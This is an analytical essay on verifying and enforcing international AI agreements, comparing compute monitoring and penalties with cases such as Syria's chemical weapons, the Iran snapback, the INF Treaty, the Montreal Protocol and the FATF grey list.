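Large data centres are about as easy to find as nuclear missile silos, and there are far fewer advanced chip factories than uranium mines. But a data centre, unlike a silo, can serve many purposes. Inspectors can also detect traces of nuclear material in dust on a wall, while chips leave no trace when someone moves them. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. This is easier for future chips than for the millions already sold.

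Dual use is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, and an instrument can measure the difference. No comparable measurement of a chip can distinguish civilian from military use. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology and how deeply it is embedded in ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to check because it is plainly military and separate from ordinary industry. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Frontier computing falls between them, because the hardware is as visible as a silo but its use is hard to identify.

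The comparison with uranium fails most clearly on efficiency. Engineers have found cheaper ways to enrich uranium, but the amount needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same, so a safeguard based on kilograms lasts for decades. The computing needed for a given AI capability, however, keeps falling. If better algorithms cut it to a third every year, for example, a model that first took 29,000 chips and 100 days to train would take about 3,200 chips for the same period after two years, and about 360 after four. That is far below the scale that Baker and colleagues think inspectors can monitor. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that heavy use of computing after training could also undermine such limits.

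Chip monitoring can still be useful as AI development gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how falling costs let more people reach a given level of performance, but also let those with the most computing power go further than before. The newest capabilities are therefore likely to appear first in the largest data centres, which are the easiest to monitor.

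Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to understand a new capability and prepare defences before others can copy it. If this work took too long, governments could limit chip production or the largest experiments on algorithms, at considerable cost. A treaty on chips would thus need regular revision or an end date, unlike the 8 kg rule for plutonium.

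### Why autonomy in weapons is harder to check

Counting chips does little to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Baker and colleagues point out that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. A drone that recognises tanks can run its software on the kind of chip found in a phone, and training that software may not require a large data centre. Inspectors trying to track the supply of such chips would have to track much of the world's consumer electronics.

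The difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may also be a single software setting. A drone that waits for a person to approve each target can look identical from outside to one that does not. Some older weapons already have both modes, such as the American Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles and can fire automatically or wait for its crew's permission. The two missiles at Votkinsk differed by 20 cm in the length of one stage, which no software update could change. A drone's code can be changed after an inspection, so an inspector who had read all of it could not be sure the drone was still running the same code the next day.

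A country could comply honestly for years and then change its entire fleet within hours at the start of a war, leaving almost no time for a warning. Even perfect knowledge of the software would not settle every case, because the Geneva definition also depends on the commander's order.

Records of past attacks would be more realistic to check. Weapons could log who approved each strike, and the owner could hand over hashes of the logs as the logs were created, so that nobody could rewrite them later without being detected. An investigator could then ask for the record of a particular attack. But states would have to reveal wartime data, perhaps to an enemy, and a log would show only how the army had used a weapon, not what else the weapon could do.

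Limits on hardware would be easier to verify. States could count armed drones above a certain size, or restrict their range, as they did with missiles. Such limits would slow an arms race in drones, whether or not the drones were autonomous. But they would also restrict drones that a person controls throughout, and the armies that now depend on those drones would be reluctant to accept the limits.

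## What happens after a violation

After a violation is detected, four more steps usually have to succeed before a penalty takes effect. Someone must establish who was responsible (attribution), and a body with authority must declare that a party broke the rule (a formal finding). States must then decide on a response and carry it out.

A government that expects one step to fail will discount the penalty. If each step has an 80% chance of success, all four succeed only 41% of the time. In the first example of the compliance condition, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would then rise from 22% to 54%.

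### Syria and the missing vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. But attacks with chlorine and sarin continued.

Inspectors could confirm chemical attacks in Syria but had no mandate to identify the attackers. In 2015 the Security Council therefore set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism, which attributed three attacks to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State. Britain, France and the United States then proposed asset freezes, travel bans and other sanctions on 21 Syrian people, companies and organisations. The proposal won nine votes in February 2017, but Russia and China vetoed it (United Nations, *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft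 Resolution*). Russia called the evidence unconvincing. Ethiopia, which abstained, also thought the conclusions were not firm enough.

That November Russia vetoed even a 30-day extension of the investigation, though 12 Security Council members voted for it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). After the first veto stopped the decision on a response, this one also stopped investigators from establishing who was responsible.

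In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the problem through their conference, where no state has a veto. They gave the treaty's secretariat, at the OPCW, the power to identify attackers. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) describes what followed for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Syrian aircraft drop sarin twice and chlorine once | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 |
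| Inspectors report on the use of chemical weapons | November 2017 and June 2018 |
| Investigators attribute the attacks to Syria | April 2020 |
| The executive council gives Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons | July 2020 |
| The director-general reports that Syria has done nothing required of it | October 2020 |
| The conference suspends some of Syria's rights | 21 April 2021 |

The process took just over four years, long enough for about 15 consecutive 100-day AI training runs. Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, reports that the final vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that this was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights since it began work in 1997.

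Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for election to the executive council and hold office in the OPCW. These losses mattered little to a government fighting for survival. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, the envoy of the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad dates the last documented chemical attack to 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell. The envoy had reason to blame the old government, but physical evidence also points to continued violations. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, and that more than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the programme.

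Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after meeting all the council's demands. By late May 2026 it had met none of them. But the new government was cooperating, and in November 2025 the members had allowed the council to consider "any progress made", in a decision that they said created no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). This was sensible, since continued punishment would have fallen on people who had overthrown the violator. However, the case offers little evidence that the penalty worked, because the loss of voting rights had nothing to do with the change of government.

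### Iran and the reversed veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran expected Russia or China to veto any new sanctions, so they created a procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", that could restore the old ones without a vote. Under resolution 2231, any participant in the agreement could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions alone.

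The United States was the first to try to use the Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" mechanism to restore UN sanctions, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Almost every other Security Council member replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. France said that Iran had exceeded every limit in the agreement and restricted inspections. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that on 19 September only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against. The proposal needed nine votes to pass, so nobody had to veto it. A Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the agreement failed by the same vote a week later, according to United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt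 Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the sanctions returned on schedule.

The mechanism worked in 30 days, but the three European governments had waited about six years to use it. France said Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019. The Europeans preferred to hold the mechanism in reserve as a threat, and used it only when it was about to expire in October 2025. They also faced the awkward question of who had broken the agreement first. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying for a time after the United States left and reimposed its own sanctions, and China argued that American pressure had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance.

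Enforcing the sanctions proved harder than restoring them. An independent panel was supposed to monitor them, but the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and never did. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Russia argues that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the Council no longer has a role in the matter (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). China has long been the main buyer of Iran's oil, so the sanctions lose much of their force when China considers them void.

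A reversed vote therefore stops a violator's allies from blocking a decision. But it also gives a single accuser a great deal of power, and would be dangerous if governments could invoke it on thin evidence.

The pressure may also push Iran out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives inspectors access to the country. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Two months later Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*).

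### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave. Article X of the treaty allows a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice.

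North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal a day before it took effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 announced that it would leave the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice ten years earlier.

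The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council a month later. Detection, attribution and the formal finding had all worked, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council did little more than express concern. It imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. Much heavier sanctions followed in 2016 and 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, two and a half years before the same thing happened over Iran.

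Few governments would accept a demanding treaty that they could never leave, even though withdrawal clauses seem to invite this kind of exit. A state that wants to leave but is not allowed to may suspend the treaty instead, as Ukraine did with the landmine treaty. What happens during and after the notice period matters more than whether a treaty allows withdrawal. The period should be long enough for the other parties to respond before the departing state gains much, and inspections should continue until it ends.

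Three months' notice of withdrawal would be very short for AI. A state could buy chips and build data centres while complying, give notice, and begin a forbidden 100-day training run on the day it left. If its rivals had waited until then to prepare, they would be months behind. A longer notice period would help, as would a duty to explain the decision to the other parties in person. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. Suppliers can also demand in advance that a departing state return nuclear equipment, but this wouldn't work for model weights because the state could easily keep a copy.

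### Material breach and the end of the INF Treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out what parties may do when another party commits a material breach. A material breach is either rejecting the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties, the injured party may end it or suspend all or part of it.

The options are narrower when there are many parties. If the other parties all agree, they can end or suspend the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A state particularly affected by the breach can suspend the treaty in its dealings with the violator. Any other party can also stop complying if the breach radically changes every other party's position. This last rule suits disarmament treaties and probably a limit on AI training, since a single secret programme could leave every other party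 behind. The rule would then release them all from the limit just when the race was most likely to restart.

States can also put pressure on a violator through countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. But there is usually no judge under treaty law to rule on a breach, so each government decides for itself whether one has happened.

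No neutral body ever ruled on whether Russia had violated the INF Treaty. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia replied that the missile's range was 480 km, just under the 500 km at which the ban began, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its commission could not settle a dispute unless both sides agreed. NATO governments backed the American finding in December 2018.

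The United States declared a material breach, suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left six months later. This response was legal, but it barely hurt Russia. Russia had already deployed the missile and could now do so openly, while the United States did not test its first comparable missile until two weeks after the treaty ended. Ending a treaty does little to punish a violator that wants the weapon more than the treaty. Still, staying in would have meant observing a limit that, in the American view, Russia was ignoring. American officials also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined.

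### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, deals with violations much more successfully. It combines trade restrictions, funding and a committee that tries to fix problems before punishing anyone.

Members had to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals concerned, from non-members in 1990, and stop exporting to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would therefore lose members as suppliers of CFCs or, if it made its own, as customers. It would lose more trade as more countries joined. Non-members were exempt if they could show they were keeping to the limits.

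Poorer countries had an extra ten years to meet the early limits. From 1991, a fund financed by richer members also paid the added cost of switching to other chemicals, and it has since approved more than $4 billion in grants. This gave countries such as India and China a reason to join, and something to lose if they failed to comply.

A committee of ten members handles breaches. Another member or the secretariat can bring a case, and a country can report itself if it expects to break the rules. In 1995 Russia said that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The members agreed on a new timetable, restricted where Russia could export CFCs and tied international aid to its progress. Russia objected to the trade limits, but shut its last CFC plants in 2000. The help and the negotiated timetable fit Chayes and Chayes's view of compliance, while the threat behind them fits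 that of Downs and colleagues. It is unclear from this case which mattered more.

Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In their 2022 assessment, scientists expected the ozone layer to recover by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The Protocol has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities closed illegal factories, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019 without anyone imposing sanctions. The Chinese government had not ordered the production and had little reason to protect it, which made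 cooperation much easier than it would be with a government that was itself cheating.

Several conditions helped. A small number of companies made most CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter, and they could sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if other countries did nothing, so the country with the most influence did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone with good instruments could detect cheating by measuring the air. A delay of several years was tolerable because ozone loss builds up slowly.

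Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody sells a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does. If a case took seven years, as the CFC-11 case did, a leading developer might gain a lasting advantage in that time. Money and technical help could still bring in countries with weak regulators, but they are less likely to restrain a government that breaks the rules because it wants to win.

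### Penalties proposed for AI

Wasil and colleagues list how to respond to confirmed violations of AI agreements as one of the questions for future research. The main options so far differ in who could use them and how quickly they would work.

| Response | Is it credible? | Is it proportionate? | Could it prevent breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping exports of AI chips | Yes, for the United States and its allies; less so against them | Yes, since governments can adjust it | Rarely, because existing chips keep working |
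| Refusing cloud computing | Yes, against companies that rent | Yes | Yes, unless the violator has its own computers |
| Ending access to shared technology | Yes, if others control the access | Yes | Only if the violator depends on it |
| Pausing a model under a conditional treaty | Only if its home government cooperates | Yes | Yes, if it happens during training |
| Sabotage | Disputed | Difficult to control | Possibly, by causing delay |

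#### Chips, trade and shared technology

Stopping chip exports is the most familiar option because the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. But those restrictions apply without any agreement, so they don't reward compliance. A threat to withhold chips deters a violation only if the other side would otherwise get them. An AI agreement could copy the Iranian model by relaxing the restrictions while China complied and restoring them after a breach. Chips already sold would remain in China, however. A country with a million advanced chips needs fewer than 3% of them for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, and an export ban would not interrupt the run.

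The threat would also be harder to use against the United States, because the other parties would need Dutch or Taiwanese companies to stop supplying their countries' most important ally. China could restrict rare earth exports, but this would also affect chipmakers and carmakers in countries that had kept the agreement.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several trade proposals. Under one, by Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify that states meet agreed standards, and each certified state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This resembles the Montreal Protocol, and would matter most to countries that want to sell AI services abroad. The paper also cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. But trade penalties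 take months or years to hurt, and a government that expects a decisive lead in AI may not mind losing some exports.

Cloud providers could act much faster, since they can close an account within hours. In another proposal, states would license large training runs and providers would refuse service to unlicensed companies. This is a good response to a company that rents its computers, but it does nothing against a state or large developer that owns them.

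Some proposals would attract members with a joint research laboratory or access to its models, which raises the same issue of control. The operator can immediately cut off a violator that uses a model over the internet, but it cannot cut off one that has received the weights. In either case, the penalty falls hardest on countries that rely on the shared model, which are seldom the ones closest to a breakout.

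#### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which public AI safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold at intervals during training. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its members would need to include the United States and China.

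The pause is proportionate because it applies to one model and can end when the risk does. It could also be fast, since the examinations would happen before training finished. But the pause is a safety measure for a dangerous model, and the proposal sets no penalty for a state that lets a paused project continue. Member states "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. A government can stop a company with fines or court orders, but in this case the government itself may want the project to continue.

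An institute may also hesitate to condemn a model that its own government is counting on. If a foreign institute disagreed, the treaty would need a rule for deciding between them. One option, borrowed from snapback, would be to start a pause when any recognised institute raised a serious concern and continue it unless a majority voted to lift it. That would prevent a deadlock from favouring the developer. But rivals could use false alarms to delay each other, so the rule would need a short time limit and some penalty for unfounded complaints.

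#### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on states to protect themselves. It argues that a state that sees a rival close to dominance in AI will sabotage the rival's project. The state would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, could go as far as striking data centres. Since every major power can do this, each should expect an attempt at dominance to fail. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities.

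Unlike the other responses, this one needs no vote and can take away what the violator gained, which matters most when a single breach may give the violator a decisive advantage.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough to deter anyone. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, and no obvious point separates ordinary competition from a bid for dominance. A state might miss the decisive advance and strike too late, or mistake a routine training run for one and strike too early. Developers could also make their work harder to attack by spreading it across many sites or putting data centres underground. Even if a cyberattack ruined a training run, the researchers and their methods would remain.

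Earlier sabotage supports this last doubt. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them, but the attack delayed its programme, and a delay of a few months could be valuable in a fast AI race. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to find, because Iraq responded by expanding its secret work, including the enrichment programme that inspectors missed until 1991.

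Proportionality is a greater problem. Covert interference with one training run may be proportionate, but a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that kills far more people than the violation might have. International law permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run would not normally count as an armed attack. Leaders who doubt that a rival would accept these risks may go ahead with the violation.

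Threats of sabotage could also undermine verification. An agreement would require states to declare where their largest data centres are, and an attacker could use that list to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments would then refuse inspections they might otherwise accept. Without those inspections, a government would have to rely more on its own spies, and could act on evidence no one else had examined and attack a project that was within the limits.

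## Non-binding arrangements that work without a treaty

Governments usually have to agree that a state broke a treaty before they can penalize it under that treaty, and in Syria's case that took years. Some agreements with no legal force have still changed what governments do, either because banks, foreign regulators or dissidents applied pressure or because the governments themselves wanted to get rid of the weapons concerned.

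### Why governments choose informal agreements

An informal agreement can be made quickly because nobody has to ratify it. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in days, through letters and private talks. An informal agreement can also stay secret. As part of that settlement, President Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he could hardly have kept that secret if the Senate had needed to vote on it. Governments can also revise an informal agreement as circumstances change, and leave it without breaking the law.

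Domestic politics also makes non-binding arrangements attractive. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Sokov and Potter (2018) recommended steps that a president can take without the legislature, because they expected new arms control talks to meet heavy resistance, especially in the United States.

Speed is a strong argument for non-binding arrangements on AI, because frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations, as Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. The ease of leaving such arrangements is more of a problem, because it also helps a government planning a breakout.

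### Banks and the grey list

The Group of Seven governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding, but they are specific. For example, banks should check the identity of anyone making a one-off transaction above $15,000 and keep records for at least five years. Experts from other countries visit each country and grade both its laws and how well those laws work. More than 200 countries and territories have accepted these reviews.

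Countries with serious gaps go on one of two public lists. Those on the grey list have promised to close the gaps by agreed dates, while the black list is for the worst cases. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 grey-list countries in June. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), the black list in October contained Iran and North Korea, against which the FATF calls for countermeasures, and Burma, for which it asks only for closer checks.

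Monaco's case shows how a country gets off the FATF grey list. Monaco was listed in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). Two years later, the FATF gave its reforms preliminary approval but still required an on-site assessment, as Tanti (2026) reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*. Monaco left the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The FATF warned Vietnam about slow reform the same day, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

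Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. The harm comes from banks, which may decide that serving a customer in a listed country isn't worth the risk of being penalized by their own regulators. In 2012 HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion over weak controls on money laundering. When the lists changed in October, the US Treasury told American banks to consider the FATF's position in their risk policies. The *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) from a regulator in the Bahamas encourages firms to take grey-listing into account even though the FATF doesn't ask for extra checks.

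Morse (2019) called this "market enforcement" in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She argued that listing led banks to move money out of listed countries and significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

#### How much does listing cost?

Economists disagree about the size of the effect. Morse compared 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, ten of them grey-listed, and found that listing cut bank inflows by 15–16%. But that comparison left out most of the listed countries because of gaps in the data. In a simpler model that covers 47 listed countries and 88 others, the estimated fall is only 2–3%, which could easily be chance.

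Payment records give firmer evidence of a modest effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) describes a study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki that used monthly data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. Listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change consistently.

Kida and Paetzold's own estimate is much larger. They examined quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, using an algorithm to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average when a country was put on the grey list.

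*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) uses a similar method and finds a fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is $325–650 million, compared with $1.9 billion on the earlier estimate. The paper also compares flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and finds a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This second estimate is less likely to include the effects of a country's general economic trouble, but it may understate the total cost because some investors leave during the review.

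Grey-listing probably does hurt countries, but less than the most-quoted figures suggest, and mainly emerging economies that are open to trade and foreign capital. Banks already screen customers against hundreds of lists and buy detailed files on individual clients, so they may learn little from a country's grey-listing. Yet governments still rewrite their laws to avoid being listed, and some may be responding more to the harm they expect than to what banks actually do.

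Countries recover only 40–70% of the lost inflows after they leave the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. This partial recovery gives countries a reason to avoid being listed, but it also reduces the reward for reform once they are. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that they measured financial pressure, not whether money laundering decreased.

FATF pressure is also weakest against powerful states, the ones a norm against AI racing would most have to restrain. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but it has not put Russia on its blacklist or its grey list.

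### Bank capital and access to big markets

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, has no power to make law. In its 1988 accord, it asked international banks to hold capital, mainly their shareholders' money, equal to at least 8% of their assets weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so it required $8 million of capital. A mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to a rich country's government did not count.

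National regulators then wrote the standard into their own rules, so a bank that fell short broke domestic law. The United States and Britain had agreed on a common standard in early 1987, and other countries, including Japan, had to worry that their banks would lose access to New York and London if they did not join. Lenders and investors also came to treat the ratios as a sign of a bank's health, so even countries without these rules had some reason to adopt them.

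Banks gamed the standard even though it was precise. They had to hold as much capital against a loan to a very safe company as against a loan to a shaky one, so they had a reason to sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones. The Committee has revised the standard several times since, most extensively after the 2008 financial crisis.

The Basel Committee also began grading its members' rules. In 2014 it rated the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, with little consequence for the EU. More recently, the EU has twice postponed new capital rules for banks' trading because the United States had not adopted its version and European banks might be at a disadvantage. As in the stag hunt, regulators who all see the benefit of a common standard still wait for each other to act, and the Committee has no way to resolve this when the largest market is the one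 hesitating.

### Helsinki and the dissidents

In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, 35 states promised to respect human rights, with no banks or regulators to enforce the promise. The Soviet Union agreed because it wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders in return. The signatories also agreed to publish the text at home, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others set up a group in Moscow to collect evidence of violations of the Helsinki Final Act and send it to the other signatories. Similar groups followed elsewhere, including Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. They asked their governments only to keep a public promise, and that demand was harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda. Review meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna gave Western diplomats regular occasions to raise the cases.

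Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The Moscow group disbanded in September 1982 because so few of its members were still free. The Soviet government released hundreds of political prisoners in the late 1980s, but by then Gorbachev was seeking better relations with the West anyway. The Final Act gave reformers and foreign governments a list of things to ask for, but it is much less clear that it could have changed the conduct of a government that did not want to reform.

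Non-binding AI principles could work in the same way if employees or journalists used them to embarrass companies or ministries that broke them. Companies' own pledges could be used similarly. The pressure would be uneven, though, because it depends on people being able to speak out. A researcher in California who reports a broken promise may lose their job, while one in a Chinese state laboratory may face much harsher punishment.

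### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and cancel several missile programmes. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list that included nuclear artillery shells and mines, as Bidgood and Revill (2026) recount in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*. The United States and the Soviet Union had taken about a decade to negotiate the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which they signed that July.

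The promises in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992 were politically but not legally binding, and neither side could verify them, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. Still, the American nuclear stockpile fell by 50% between 1990 and 1994 (Koch 2018, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*), its largest reduction in so short a time. Neither country let the other count its weapons, so the United States could not confirm how many of the promised weapons Russia had destroyed.

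The arrangement could work without inspections because neither leader faced a prisoner's dilemma over these weapons. Each benefited from getting rid of them whatever the other did. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons, so he wanted fewer of them in the field quickly, and he was ready to go ahead even if Gorbachev did nothing. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of its nuclear weapons, and Bush needed to cut spending. Gorbachev faced a deepening economic crisis, and a Soviet official calculated that his measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

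Rivals do not always reciprocate unilateral restraint. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the two countries never agreed a joint moratorium. Bidgood and Revill still think the gesture helped revive talks on limiting tests. They also expect a rival to reciprocate more readily when both sides are at similar stages of modernising their weapons, and when the step involves a sacrifice and is hard to reverse.

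AI currently fits these conditions badly. Both leading countries are still building AI systems, and a company can reverse a pause on training by restarting its computers. A developer might more plausibly give up something it gains little from, such as letting AI systems approve their own access to the internet, and invite its competitors to do the same.

### Export control groups

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and publishes guidelines on what to sell and under what conditions. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded by seven governments in 1987, has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km.

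Neither group can order a member to do anything. Each government puts the agreed list into its own licensing law, and a company that exports a listed item without a licence commits an offence at home. The groups also tell members about refused licences, so that a buyer turned away in one country can't simply go to the next. This model is useful because an exporter loses less by refusing a sale if its rivals refuse too.

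Members bend the rules when a sale matters enough. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition under American pressure, and China has since supplied reactors to Pakistan over other members' objections. In 2020 the United States decided to treat slower drones as if they fell below the missile group's strictest category. China, which is not a member, was already selling armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down. Competition from outside the group thus strained the arrangement, and the flexibility that makes informal rules attractive let the United States loosen them by itself.

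Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, agree on control lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used its membership to impede updates, and that some observers suspect it stays mainly to gather intelligence. The other members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and any decision would need Russia's agreement.

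In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several European countries adopted very similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on them. They could do this because Wassenaar's rules had always taken their force from national law. However, this leaves the formal Wassenaar list behind the technology, and smaller countries that simply copy the list will miss the new items.

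### What the working cases have in common

| Arrangement | Precise standard | Regular review | Outsiders who can impose a cost | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Yes | Yes | Banks and investors | Yes |
| Basel | Yes | Yes | Regulators of big markets; lenders | Yes |
| Helsinki | Partly | Every few years | Foreign governments, using dissidents' reports | Rarely |
| 1991 withdrawals | Yes | No | None | No |
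| Nuclear and missile suppliers | Yes | Members compare notes | Mainly the United States, through sanctions | Yes |
| Wassenaar | Yes, but slow to update | Members compare notes | Few | Yes |

The 1991 withdrawals succeeded without most of these features because both leaders already wanted the result. When a government would rather not comply, national law and a damaging reaction from outside seem to matter most. Wassenaar suggests that membership matters too. It decides by consensus, as the FATF and the Basel Committee usually do, but most members of those two bodies want the standards to work.

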